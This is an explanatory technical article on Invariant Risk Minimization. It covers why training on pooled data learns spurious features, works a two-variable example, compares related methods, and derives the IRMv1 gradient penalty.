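# Invariant Risk Minimization: what it aims at, how its penalty works and where it fails

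## The problem of predictors that fail on new data sources

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they also work on sources they were not trained on. It searches for a predictor that uses only relationships between input and label that hold in every training source. A relationship that is stronger in one source than in another counts as unreliable, even if it improves predictions on the training data. In a 2019 conference keynote, *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, Bottou described the aim as learning what several datasets of the same concept have in common when each has its own biases. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned that aim into a training objective.

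### Ordinary training and its assumption

Supervised training starts from n labeled examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y. A loss function ℓ scores how far a prediction f(x) lies from y, and training picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the distribution that the data come from. We can't compute this directly, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimizes the average loss over a sample instead.

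Training error is a sound substitute for error on future examples if there are enough training examples for the model's flexibility, and if future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The second condition often fails in practice. In the dialogue that closes the IRM paper, a character recalls a professor calling this assumption "the big lie in machine learning".

Standard practice also hides the failure. People usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which makes the two sets alike. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. A good test score then shows that the model can handle more digits from the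 same mix of writers, but it is little evidence that the model can handle a new group. Shuffling also discards the record of how the data vary from one group to another.

### Cows, camels and camera traps

The standard illustration is a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. ERM does not penalize this, because it minimizes training error and background color does predict the label in the training data.

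A network may rely on the background even when the animal is in the picture, partly because ERM favors any feature that lowers the error. Neural networks also tend to learn simple features even when a more complex feature in the same image is more informative, according to earlier work reviewed in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesizes that a network quickly learns a simple pattern that fits most examples, then memorizes the minority that contradict it. If so, including a few pictures of cows on beaches in the training set does little good, because the network can memorize them individually and keep its rule about color.

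The cow story has some evidence behind it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image-labeling service recognized a cow in an alpine pasture but missed cows on a beach. Those were a handful of pictures chosen to make a point, and their main experiment is much better evidence. They used images from twenty camera traps (fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal passes) in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten of the locations had an error rate of 19.06% at those locations and 41.04% at new ones, although the region and the species were the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. So scenery is probably not the whole explanation, and lighting and camera type may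 matter as well.

Models trained on far more data have the same weakness. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP, a large model that matches images to text, to African camera-trap images. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones. Part of that drop must come from the difference in species between the continents.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 photographs in which an accompanying object or background misleads a model, such as ski poles held by a person who is walking. All fifteen vision-language models they tested scored 37.9% or lower on multiple-choice questions about these photographs, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The selection exaggerates this gap, because every question came from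 an error made by GPT-4o, one of the fifteen models. Still, the result suggests that broad training data had not removed the problem by 2025.

### Environments and worst-case risk

IRM starts by keeping data from different environments separate instead of shuffling it together. An environment is a data source or collection condition, such as a place, a period, a measuring instrument or an experimental condition, with its own joint distribution over inputs and labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, which share a task but differ in vocabulary, style and local biases.

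Comparing environments shows what is wrong with relying on the green background to recognize cows. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, and 90% in another's. Green is associated with cows in both countries, but the strength of the association varies. A feature is spurious if its relationship with the label changes between environments in this way, and invariant if that relationship is the same in all of them, as it presumably is for the animal's shape.

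Spurious features can arise through different mechanisms, and Grunenwald and colleagues separate three:

- Selection bias: the way people collect the data links feature and label, as when photographers find their cows in pastures.
- Confounding: an unobserved third factor influences both. Yang and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays. That would be confounding if, say, the hospitals that use such tokens also treat more pneumonia.
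- Label-generated features: the label itself produces the feature, as a disease produces a symptom.

The goal is a predictor that does well in environments nobody has sampled yet. Write Rₑ(f) for the risk of predictor f in environment e. The quantity to minimize is the worst case,

R_OOD(f) = the maximum of Rₑ(f) over all environments e,

where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. The maximum runs over every environment that could arise, of which the training environments are only a few. Taking the maximum spares anyone from having to guess how probable each future environment is. It also makes the goal very demanding, and everything depends on which environments count as possible. Arjovsky and colleagues draw the set widely, to include hypothetical conditions such as a world with the Sun switched off, but they need some limit on it. If the label could depend on the input in any way whatever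 in a new environment, no training data would help.

### Two ways a distribution can change

A joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) is how the label depends on the input. Either factor can change between environments.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule that links picture to label has not moved, but the model has never met inputs of this kind. When the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones at all, the training data alone give no reason to expect good predictions. (IRM has limits of its own under covariate shift.)

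The other possibility is that P(Y | X) changes, so that the same input calls for a different prediction. For example, a model might predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation may have quite different chances of earning that much in two American states, because the local economy affects income and is not in the records. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, argue that missing variables make this kind of change common in tabular data. In image recognition they expect covariate shift to dominate, since people label pictures consistently.

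Changes in P(Y | X) can greatly increase a predictor's error on new data sources. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, studied a public contest in which thousands of participants struggled to predict the transition temperature of mutated enzymes, a measure of their stability, for enzyme families absent from the training data. They trained a small network on 60 families, tested it on 120 others, and estimated how much covariate shift and concept shift each added to an upper bound on the error. They attributed the failure to large differences between families in how transition temperature depends on the input.

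The type of shift in the cow-on-the-beach example depends on what counts as the input. Anyone shown the whole photograph will label it a cow, so at the level of pixels only P(X) has changed. But a network that reduces the photograph to its dominant color has only "green" or "beige" as its input, and the relationship between those colors and the label changes from one environment to the next. A harmless-looking covariate shift in the raw data can therefore change how the label depends on the features the model uses. IRM tries to choose features for which this dependence stays fixed.

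### A worked example with two inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues use a structural equation model to describe how unseen environments can differ. The model has one assignment per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and an independent noise term. Running the assignments in causal order generates data. An intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more assignments, for example by holding a variable at zero. An intervention is valid if it keeps the causal graph free of cycles, leaves the average of the label given its parents unchanged, and keeps the variance of the label's noise within a finite range. These conditions provide the limit on the set of environments that the worst-case goal requires.

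Their first example has two inputs and a numerical label. All noise is Gaussian with mean zero, and s is a variance:

- X₁ = noise of variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

X₁ is a cause of the label Y and X₂ is an effect of it, so X₂ is a label-generated feature. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The task is to predict Y with a weighted sum of the inputs, using half the squared error as the loss.

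Regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, because Y is always X₁ plus noise that has nothing to do with X₁. Regression on both inputs behaves differently. Once X₁ is known, the remaining uncertainty about Y has variance s, whereas X₂ measures Y with an error of variance only 1. The best prediction weights each clue by the inverse of its variance, which leads to

coefficient on X₁ = 1/(s + 1), coefficient on X₂ = s/(s + 1).

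The coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 0.091 and 0.909 for s = 10, and 0.048 and 0.952 for s = 20. The weight on X₂ grows relative to the weight on X₁ as the label gets noisier, so the best weights depend on the environment. X₂ is therefore a spurious feature by the definition above, even though it is an excellent predictor in both environments.

ERM would pool the two datasets in equal parts. Every average that enters the regression is linear in s, so the pooled data give the same coefficients as a single environment with s = 15, namely 0.0625 on X₁ and 0.9375 on X₂. The average training risk of this predictor is about 0.47, against 7.5 for the predictor that uses X₁ alone. Any method that minimizes training error will therefore put nearly all its weight on X₂, even with more data from the same two environments.

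Reweighting the environments does not help either. A mixture in any other proportion acts like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X₂ stays between 0.909 and 0.952. Minimizing the largest training risk instead of the average fails for the same reason. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted sum of the training risks.

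The cost appears when the environment changes. The table gives the risk of both predictors in the training environments and in three new ones.

| Environment | X₁ alone | Pooled regression on X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Training, s = 10 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Training, s = 20 | 10 | 0.48 |
| New, s = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| New, s = 10, X₂ held at 0 | 5 | 9.4 |
| New, s = 10, X₂ held at 100 | 5 | about 4,400 |

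The pooled ERM predictor is more accurate than the one based on X₁ alone when the equation for X₂ stays intact and s is above roughly 0.9, so it is the right choice for someone who can be sure of both conditions. If the label becomes much less noisy, the pooled predictor does worse than X₁ alone because it still includes the measurement error of X₂. If something interferes with X₂ itself, the pooled predictor's error grows without limit as X₂ moves away from its usual relation to Y, while the predictor based on X₁ is unaffected.

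The pooled predictor therefore has infinite worst-case risk, as does every predictor that gives X₂ any weight. A coefficient other than 1 on X₁ also makes the risk infinite, because an intervention can set X₁ to an arbitrarily large value and Y will change with it. Only the rule "predict X₁" has a finite worst-case risk, which is half the largest noise variance allowed.

Fitting a regression on both inputs to each training dataset separately gives slightly different weights on X₂, 0.909 in one environment and 0.952 in the other, while regressing on X₁ alone gives exactly the same weight in both. The difference in the X₂ weights is a sign of the problem, but pooling the data before training erases it.

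## What IRM asks for

IRM is based on the fact that the best weights on a spurious feature differ between environments. It splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. (w is usually called a classifier even when the label is a number.) IRM aims to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment.

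Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a constrained problem, in which w ∘ Φ means "apply Φ, then w":

minimize, over Φ and w, the sum of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments e,

subject to: in every training environment e, w has the lowest risk Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) of all classifiers w̄.

A pair that meets the constraint is an invariant predictor. The objective is bilevel, meaning it contains further optimization problems. Checking a single candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment, which takes too much computation for a deep network. In practice, people use IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on a gradient.

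The constraint applies to the classifier and leaves the error free to vary. In the two-input example, predicting Y from X₁ has a risk of 5 in one training environment and 10 in the other. It still qualifies, because a coefficient of 1 is the best choice in both. (Risk Extrapolation, a rival method, does push the risks to be equal.)

### Which representations qualify

For the usual losses, the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. Take all the examples in environment e whose features equal some value h, and let m be their average label and v the variance of their labels. If the classifier predicts c for these examples, its expected loss (half the squared error) is

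½(c − m)² + ½v.

Only the first term depends on c, so the best prediction is m. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, gives the same answer. For a label that is 0 or 1, the expected loss of predicting probability c is −m log c − (1 − m) log(1 − c), which is lowest at c = m.

One classifier can therefore be optimal in every environment only if each feature value has the same average label in all the environments where it occurs. If a feature value h occurs in just one environment, the classifier can predict that environment's average label for h without conflicting with the others.

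The overlap condition is a weakness. If Φ keeps enough of the scenery in a camera-trap picture to identify the camera, no feature value occurs at two locations, leaving nothing to compare across locations. A classifier with a separate rule for each location then satisfies the constraint and counts as invariant.

This reading also assumes that w can be any function. If w has to be linear, the constraint is weaker, because only the best linear coefficients have to be the same across environments.

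The table shows the test's result for each subset of inputs in the two-input example. The residual variance is the label variance that remains after the best prediction.

| Inputs used | Best coefficients, s = 10 | Best coefficients, s = 20 | Residual variance, s = 10 | Residual variance, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 20 | 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
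| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Φ could also blend the inputs into a single feature aX₁ + bX₂. The best coefficient on that feature is

s(a + 2b) / (s(a² + 2ab + 2b²) + b²),

which is the same for both values of s only if b = 0 or a + 2b = 0. The case b = 0 is X₁ again. In the other case the coefficient is zero, because the feature has no correlation with Y. So there are exactly two linear invariant predictors here, "predict X₁" and "always predict 0".

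The constant predictor satisfies the constraint. If Φ sends every input to the same value, the classifier can only choose a single number, and the best choice is the average label, which is zero in both environments. The objective excludes this predictor because its summed risk is 10 + 20 = 30, compared with 5 + 10 = 15 for X₁. The pooled regression on both inputs would have a lower summed risk, about 0.94, but it fails the constraint.

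A constant predictor is not always invariant. If 10% of patients in one hospital have a disease and 30% in another, the average label differs between the environments. In that case, there may be no invariant predictor.

### Four other demands on the same example

Pooled training imposes no condition across environments, so it puts a weight of 0.9375 on X₂. The three other approaches that Arjovsky and colleagues consider use the fact that the data is separated into environments, but each imposes a condition that X₁ cannot meet or that does not favor X₁.

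**Minimizing the worst training risk.** Distributionally robust optimization chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of distributions. Over the training environments, it minimizes the largest value of Rₑ(f) − rₑ, where the baseline rₑ adjusts for some environments being harder than others. Without baselines, the worst environment in the example is always s = 20, because the risk of a linear rule never falls as s rises. The method therefore returns the best regression for that environment, which puts a weight of 0.952 on X₂ and is further from the invariant rule than the pooled regression. If each baseline is half the label's variance, the method compares how much variance a predictor explains in each environment. The worst environment after this adjustment is s = 10, and the weight is 0.909.

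Changing the baselines rₑ does not help, because the problem is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum of the training risks whatever their values. The proof rewrites the problem as minimizing a number M subject to Rₑ(f) − rₑ ≤ M for every e. The multipliers on these constraints are the weights, and the baselines drop out of the gradient because they are constants. This argument applies only when the worst case is taken over the training environments. Adding environments with large interventions on X₂ would lead to a predictor that uses X₁, since the OOD goal is itself a worst case, but nobody has data from those environments.

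Many methods for domain adaptation (transferring a model from one data source to another) look for features that have the same distribution in both sources. X₁ doesn't, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Neither does any other linear feature. The variance of aX₁ + bX₂ is s((a + b)² + b²) + b², where s is the variance of X₁, so it differs between environments unless a and b are both zero. The sign of X₁ does have the same distribution, since X₁ is positive half the time in each environment. But the average label when X₁ is positive is about 2.5 in one environment and 3.6 in the other, so a feature can have the same distribution in both without having a stable relationship with the label.

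Matching can also do damage when the mix of labels changes. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a task in which half the labels are positive in the source and 90% in the target. Equal feature distributions force the classifier to predict "positive" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source then does so for half of the target examples, and can be right on at most 60% of them. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20%, which looks like a slip.)

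A refinement matches the distribution of the features separately for each value of the label. In the two-input example, this would keep the spurious feature, X₂, and discard the invariant one, X₁. Given Y, X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1 in both environments, while the variance of X₁ given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced IRM's closest predecessor, Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), a method for finding the causes of a variable. ICP tests whether each subset of the input variables predicts the label in the same way in every environment. For each subset, the faster version of ICP fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the prediction errors) have the same mean and variance in each environment. ICP then reports only the variables that appear in every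 subset that passes.

In gene-knockout data, for instance, the activity of one gene varied more under interventions than in ordinary observation. The difference was no longer significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

If each of ICP's tests wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 95%. When it passes, every variable ICP reports is a true cause, because ICP reports only the variables common to all passing subsets.

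The guarantee assumes that the label's noise has the same distribution in every environment, and the two-input example violates this. No subset has equal residual variances (last two columns of the table), so with unlimited data ICP rejects them all and identifies no causes. The outcome is worse with moderate data, such as a thousand examples per environment. The test then easily detects that the residual variance for X₁ doubles but usually misses differences of less than 5%, so ICP rejects X₁, accepts the subsets that contain X₂, and reports X₂ as a cause. IRM avoids this mistake because, under squared error, it requires only the average label to agree across environments.

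ICP also needs input variables that are individually meaningful, because it selects a subset of them, and no subset of pixels represents the shape of a cow. Its standard version is linear, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. IRM replaces the choice of a subset with a learned function Φ, which can in principle construct a feature like shape from the pixels.

The kinship between the two is clearest in a restatement that Lopez-Paz gave in November 2026. For cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, the IRM constraint reduces to

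Y ⊥ E | Φ(X),

where E is the environment an example came from. In words, the label is independent of the environment given the features: for anyone who knows the features, the name of the environment adds no information about the label. Peters and colleagues had proposed testing the same condition for nonlinear problems, with a subset of variables in place of Φ(X).

For labels with two classes, full independence is equivalent to equal averages, because the average determines the whole distribution. For numerical labels, full independence is stricter. In the two-input example, X₁ satisfies the squared-error version of IRM but not full independence, because the variance of Y given X₁ changes between environments.

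Lopez-Paz also turns the idea into a general rule of inquiry in the book *The Invariance Principle* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), whose axiom is "frame your problem so its answer matches across circumstances". The book treats IRM as the practical form of this rule and applies it to fairness, language models and physics, among other subjects.

### Why the direct causes are special

The conditions above are statistical, but they have a causal interpretation, which relies on the set of valid interventions. A valid intervention can change how the inputs arise but not the average label given its direct causes. Peters and colleagues allow no intervention on the label, but Arjovsky and colleagues let the variance of the label's noise change, because this happens in real data and doesn't affect the best prediction rule.

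*Invariant Risk Minimization* states that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it predicts the average label using only the label's direct causes, and that this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk.

An effect of the label, such as X₂, fails because it carries no information about Y once an intervention holds it at zero. An indirect cause fails for a similar reason. If rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause accidents, then rain predicts accidents only until somebody covers the road. Leaving out one of several direct causes also fails, because an intervention on the omitted cause can change the average label for given values of the others. Even the constant predictor fails in the two-input example, because holding X₁ at 5 moves the average label from 0 to 5.

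This leaves the full set of direct causes, whose relationship with the average label is stable by the definition of a valid intervention. The result therefore depends heavily on how broad a set of environments that definition allows. Over a narrower set, other predictors can be invariant too.

### Is labeling an image causal or anticausal?

If invariant features are direct causes, it matters whether an image causes its label. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that in handwritten digit recognition, a standard example, the label causes the image. A person intends to write a 7, and this intention produces the hand movements that produce the image. Predicting the digit from the image is therefore anticausal, meaning that it infers a cause from its effect.

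The argument rests on the assumption that the process turning causes into effects carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If so, P(effect | cause) tends to stay the same when the frequency of the causes changes, but P(cause | effect) does not. Suppose that 4% of handwritten sevens and 2% of handwritten ones come out as the same ambiguous stroke. If sevens and ones are equally common, the stroke is a seven with probability 2/3. If ones become four times as common as sevens and the 4% and 2% rates stay the same, the probability drops to 1/3.

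Schölkopf and coauthors have held to this view. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue that stable mechanisms may justify hoping for strong generalization when predicting effects from causes, but not in the many learning tasks that are anticausal, meaning they predict causes from effects. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) recalls noticing that classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems more often than causal ones.

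In the dialogue at the end of the IRM paper, Eric, one of two fictional students, argues the opposite, that most supervised learning is causal, including image classification. In a typical dataset, human annotators choose the label after looking at the image, so the image causes the label. Datasets often use several annotators per image to make the label as close to deterministic as possible. If annotators everywhere label the same way, P(Y | X) is stable.

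Both sides can be right, because one uses "label" for the writer's intention, which precedes the image, and the other uses it for the annotator's judgment, which follows it. For any particular dataset, the answer depends on how somebody obtained the labels. Irma, the other student, mentions X-ray images labelled from a biopsy of the same patient. The X-ray plays no part in producing that label, so Eric's argument does not apply.

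Schölkopf and colleagues also predict that extra unlabeled inputs should help only in anticausal problems, because the distribution of inputs carries information about P(Y | X) only in those problems. Their re-analysis of results from three earlier studies supported this. The test is less decisive for deep networks, which may benefit from unlabeled images just by learning better features.

Eric's position weakens the case for using IRM on ordinary image datasets. If P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, the complete image is already an invariant representation. If some predictor makes no errors in any environment, it satisfies the invariance constraint and has the lowest possible training risk, so ERM and IRM have the same goal. Irma accepts that ERM has a good chance of succeeding on such problems, and expects invariance to help more when P(Y | X) varies. Even when it doesn't vary,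 ERM could fail with too little data or with inputs unlike any in the training set.

### Invariant features that are not causes

The shape of a digit is a good feature for predicting its label, but the result about direct causes, taken literally, would rule it out. On Schölkopf's reading, none of the pixels cause the label, so a valid intervention could change any of them, and only the constant predictor would be left.

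P(label | shape) can be invariant even if the shape does not cause the label. If the label produces the shape by a stable process, and each class has the same frequency in every environment, then by Bayes' rule P(label | shape) is the same everywhere. If the class frequencies change, this probability changes for ambiguous strokes but barely changes for clear ones, because a clearly written 7 is almost certainly a 7 whatever the frequencies.

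In their main theorem, Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label depends linearly on some hidden features, plus noise that is independent of those features, and that the observed input is a scrambled mixture of these and other features. The hidden features may be causes of the label, but the theorem doesn't require this. They also give the example of the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way in every experiment, although it is hard to say which causes which.

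The same flexibility also lets in unwanted features. Suppose that the label's noise variance in the two-input example stays at 10, and that only the variance of X₁ differs between the training environments. The best coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are then 0.091 and 0.909 in both environments, so the regression on both inputs is invariant across them. IRM takes the invariant predictor with the lowest risk, so it will choose this regression, with a risk of 0.45, over X₁ alone, with a risk of 5, even though X₂ is an effect of the label. ICP avoids this because it keeps only the variables shared by every subset that passes its test. Those subsets are X₁ alone and X₁ with X₂, so it keeps only X₁. Any guarantee for IRM in unseen environments therefore has to assume that the training environments differ in ways that rule out predictors that use X₂.

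## From the objective to a gradient penalty

Enforcing the IRM constraint during gradient descent would require finding the best classifier for every environment again after each small change to Φ. Choosing the next change well would also require knowing how it would alter these classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this nested problem by simplifying the objective in several steps to an ordinary loss function, IRMv1.

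They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The new goal is to minimize

Σₑ [ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ],

where the sum runs over the training environments and D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e. The penalty weight λ sets how much D counts against the training loss, and λ = 0 gives back ERM. D should be zero only when w is optimal. It should also vary smoothly with Φ and w, so that gradient descent can follow its slope.

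### Measuring how far a classifier is from optimal

Suppose for now that w is linear and the loss is half the squared error. The best classifier in environment e then has a formula from ordinary least squares,

wₑ = Mₑ⁻¹ kₑ,

where the matrix Mₑ holds the average products of the features with each other, and the vector kₑ holds their average products with the label. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and wₑ.

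This choice fails on the two-input example, in which X₁ causes Y, X₂ is an effect of Y, and s is the noise variance. Let the representation output the two features X₁ and cX₂, and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X₁. The number c controls how much of X₂ gets through the representation. The best classifier puts a weight of 1/(s + 1) on the first feature and s/((s + 1)c) on the second, so the squared distance is

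(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

As c shrinks toward zero, this grows without limit, because least squares compensates for a fainter trace of X₂ with a larger coefficient. At c = 0 exactly, the second feature carries nothing, w is optimal and the distance drops to zero. The penalty therefore jumps at the one value of c that gives the invariant solution, and everywhere else its slope leads away from that value. Strong regularization of the regression didn't cure this when Arjovsky and colleagues tried it. (They also write that the distance approaches zero for very large c. By the formula it levels off at (s/(s + 1))², which is no more helpful.)

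The trouble comes from inverting Mₑ. Multiplying both sides of the formula by Mₑ gives the normal equations, Mₑ wₑ = kₑ, which describe the best classifier without an inverse. The amount by which w violates them can serve as the penalty:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖Mₑ w − kₑ‖².

In the example, the first component of Mₑ w − kₑ is s − s = 0 and the second is cs − 2cs = −cs, so the penalty is s²c². The table compares the two measures for s = 10.

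| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The second measure falls smoothly to zero as X₂ disappears from the representation. In general it is a polynomial in Φ and w, and it equals zero exactly when w is optimal.

### Why the classifier can be the number 1

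A model could still lower this penalty without becoming any more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling w leaves the predictions unchanged but halves Mₑ w − kₑ, which cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this drives the penalty toward zero.

The loophole exists because many pairs of Φ and w describe the same predictor. The classifier can undo any invertible transformation of the features, so we can fix a nonzero w in advance and learn only Φ. We then look for a representation for which this w is the best classifier in every environment. As λ grows to infinity, the solutions tend to those of the original IRM problem with linear classifiers.

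If any nonzero w will do, then w = (1, 0, …, 0) will too, and in that case only the first feature affects the prediction. This looks like a paradox, since one feature seems too few to test a whole representation. Arjovsky and colleagues resolve it for linear predictors with a theorem, their Theorem 4. Let v be the vector of weights that a predictor puts on the inputs, and let ∇Rₑ(v) be the gradient of the risk with respect to those weights. If the risks are convex and differentiable, then v is an invariant predictor for some linear representation and classifier exactly when

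v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment e.

Both directions of the proof are short.

- Suppose that v comes from a matrix Φ and a classifier w that is optimal in every environment, so v = Φᵀw. At an optimum the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero, and by the chain rule this derivative is Φ∇Rₑ(v). Multiplying it by w gives v · ∇Rₑ(v), which must therefore be zero as well.
- Suppose instead that v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment. Take the prediction itself as the only feature and let w = 1. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is then v · ∇Rₑ(v), which is zero. Since the risk is convex in w, w = 1 is the best classifier everywhere.

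So a single feature and a scalar are enough. A linear predictor passes if scaling all its weights by the same factor would not lower the risk in any environment.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove a version that also covers nonlinear representations, for half the squared error and for the logistic loss. The IRM constraint allows exactly the same predictors whether the classifier is a single scalar or a linear function of any number of features. These include every invariant predictor, but also some that are not invariant.

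### The formula

With a single feature, the violation of the normal equations is the average of Φ(X) · (Φ(X) − Y). This is also the derivative of the risk of w · Φ with respect to w, taken at w = 1. The derivative makes sense for other losses too, and for any convex loss it is zero exactly when w = 1 is the best scalar. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore arrive at IRMv1:

minimize, over Φ, Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · Gₑ² ], with Gₑ = d/dw Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1.

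Φ is now the entire predictor, and training never changes w, which is used only to take a derivative. If the network has several outputs, such as one per class, the same scalar multiplies all of them. By the chain rule, Gₑ is the average product of the prediction and the slope of the loss at that prediction. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) writes the condition in this form. The penalty replaces the nested optimization with one extra differentiation.

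Much of the later work on IRM starts from this formula. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) cites five methods from 2022 and 2023 that build on the penalty. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares five approximations of IRM, and four of them, including IRMv1, fix the classifier at 1. The fifth, IRM Games, trains a classifier for each environment and predicts with their average. Each classifier is trained to make that average perform as well as possible in its own environment. This method allows nonlinear classifiers but keeps the two-level structure that IRMv1 was designed to avoid.

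### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Deep networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and this creates a problem for a squared average. If g is the derivative for one example, the penalty needs the square of the average of g. Squaring the average over a mini-batch of size n gives too large a number. Its expected value is

Gₑ² + (variance of g)/n.

The excess can be large. For the predictor X₁ in the two-input example, g equals X₁ times the negative of the label's noise, and its variance is s². The true penalty is zero in both environments, but with mini-batches of 100 examples the naive estimate averages 1 when s = 10 and 4 when s = 20. At λ = 10,000, this adds 50,000 to an objective whose risk term is 15. The excess vanishes only if the model always predicts zero, so minimizing it would pull the model toward that useless predictor.

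Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent mini-batches from the same environment and multiplying their average derivatives:

estimate of Gₑ² = (average of g over batch 1) · (average of g over batch 2).

The errors of the two averages are independent, so the expected value of the product is exactly Gₑ². A single estimate can be negative even though Gₑ² cannot, but the errors average out over many steps. The paper's sample program splits one shuffled batch into odd-numbered and even-numbered examples and uses the two halves as the two batches.

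### The penalty on the two-input example

The two-input example is small enough to solve completely. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative in an environment with noise variance s is

Gₑ = s · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

The training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. If Gₑ is zero in both, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the square bracket is zero. Then b² = 0, which leaves a(a − 1) = 0. So the penalty vanishes only at (a, b) = (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are the two linear invariant predictors found earlier, "always predict 0" and "predict X₁". As before, the risk term selects "predict X₁".

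Pooled regression, with a = 0.0625 and b = 0.9375, gives a derivative of +0.293 in one environment and −0.293 in the other. They cancel because pooled training stops where the average gradient is zero. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so they can't cancel. But the pooled solution has a penalty of only 0.17, and its summed risk is about 14 lower than that of X₁. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for X₁ than for the pooled regression only when λ exceeds about 82.

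Above that value, the minimum of the objective still isn't at X₁. Near (1, 0), moving a little weight onto X₂ lowers the summed risk by about 30b. With the best matching adjustment to a, the penalty rises by only about 0.2b⁴. Minimizing −30b + 0.2λb⁴ gives

b ≈ (37.5/λ)^(1/3).

Minimizing the full objective numerically gives the values in the table. The last column is the risk in a new environment where s = 10 and an intervention holds X₂ at 100.

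| Penalty weight λ | a | b | Summed training risk | Risk with X₂ held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled regression) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.94 | about 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.645 | 0.548 | 3.9 | about 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.966 | 0.143 | 11.2 | 108 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 14.0 | 10.4 |
| No limit ("predict X₁") | 1 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The approximation gives 0.155 at λ = 10,000 and 0.033 at λ = 1,000,000, close to the exact minima. At the largest λ in the table, IRMv1 reduces the damage from the intervention by a factor of more than 400. But halving the weight on X₂ requires increasing λ roughly eightfold. Because an intervention can set X₂ to any value, the worst-case risk is infinite for every finite λ. The sample program published with IRM weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

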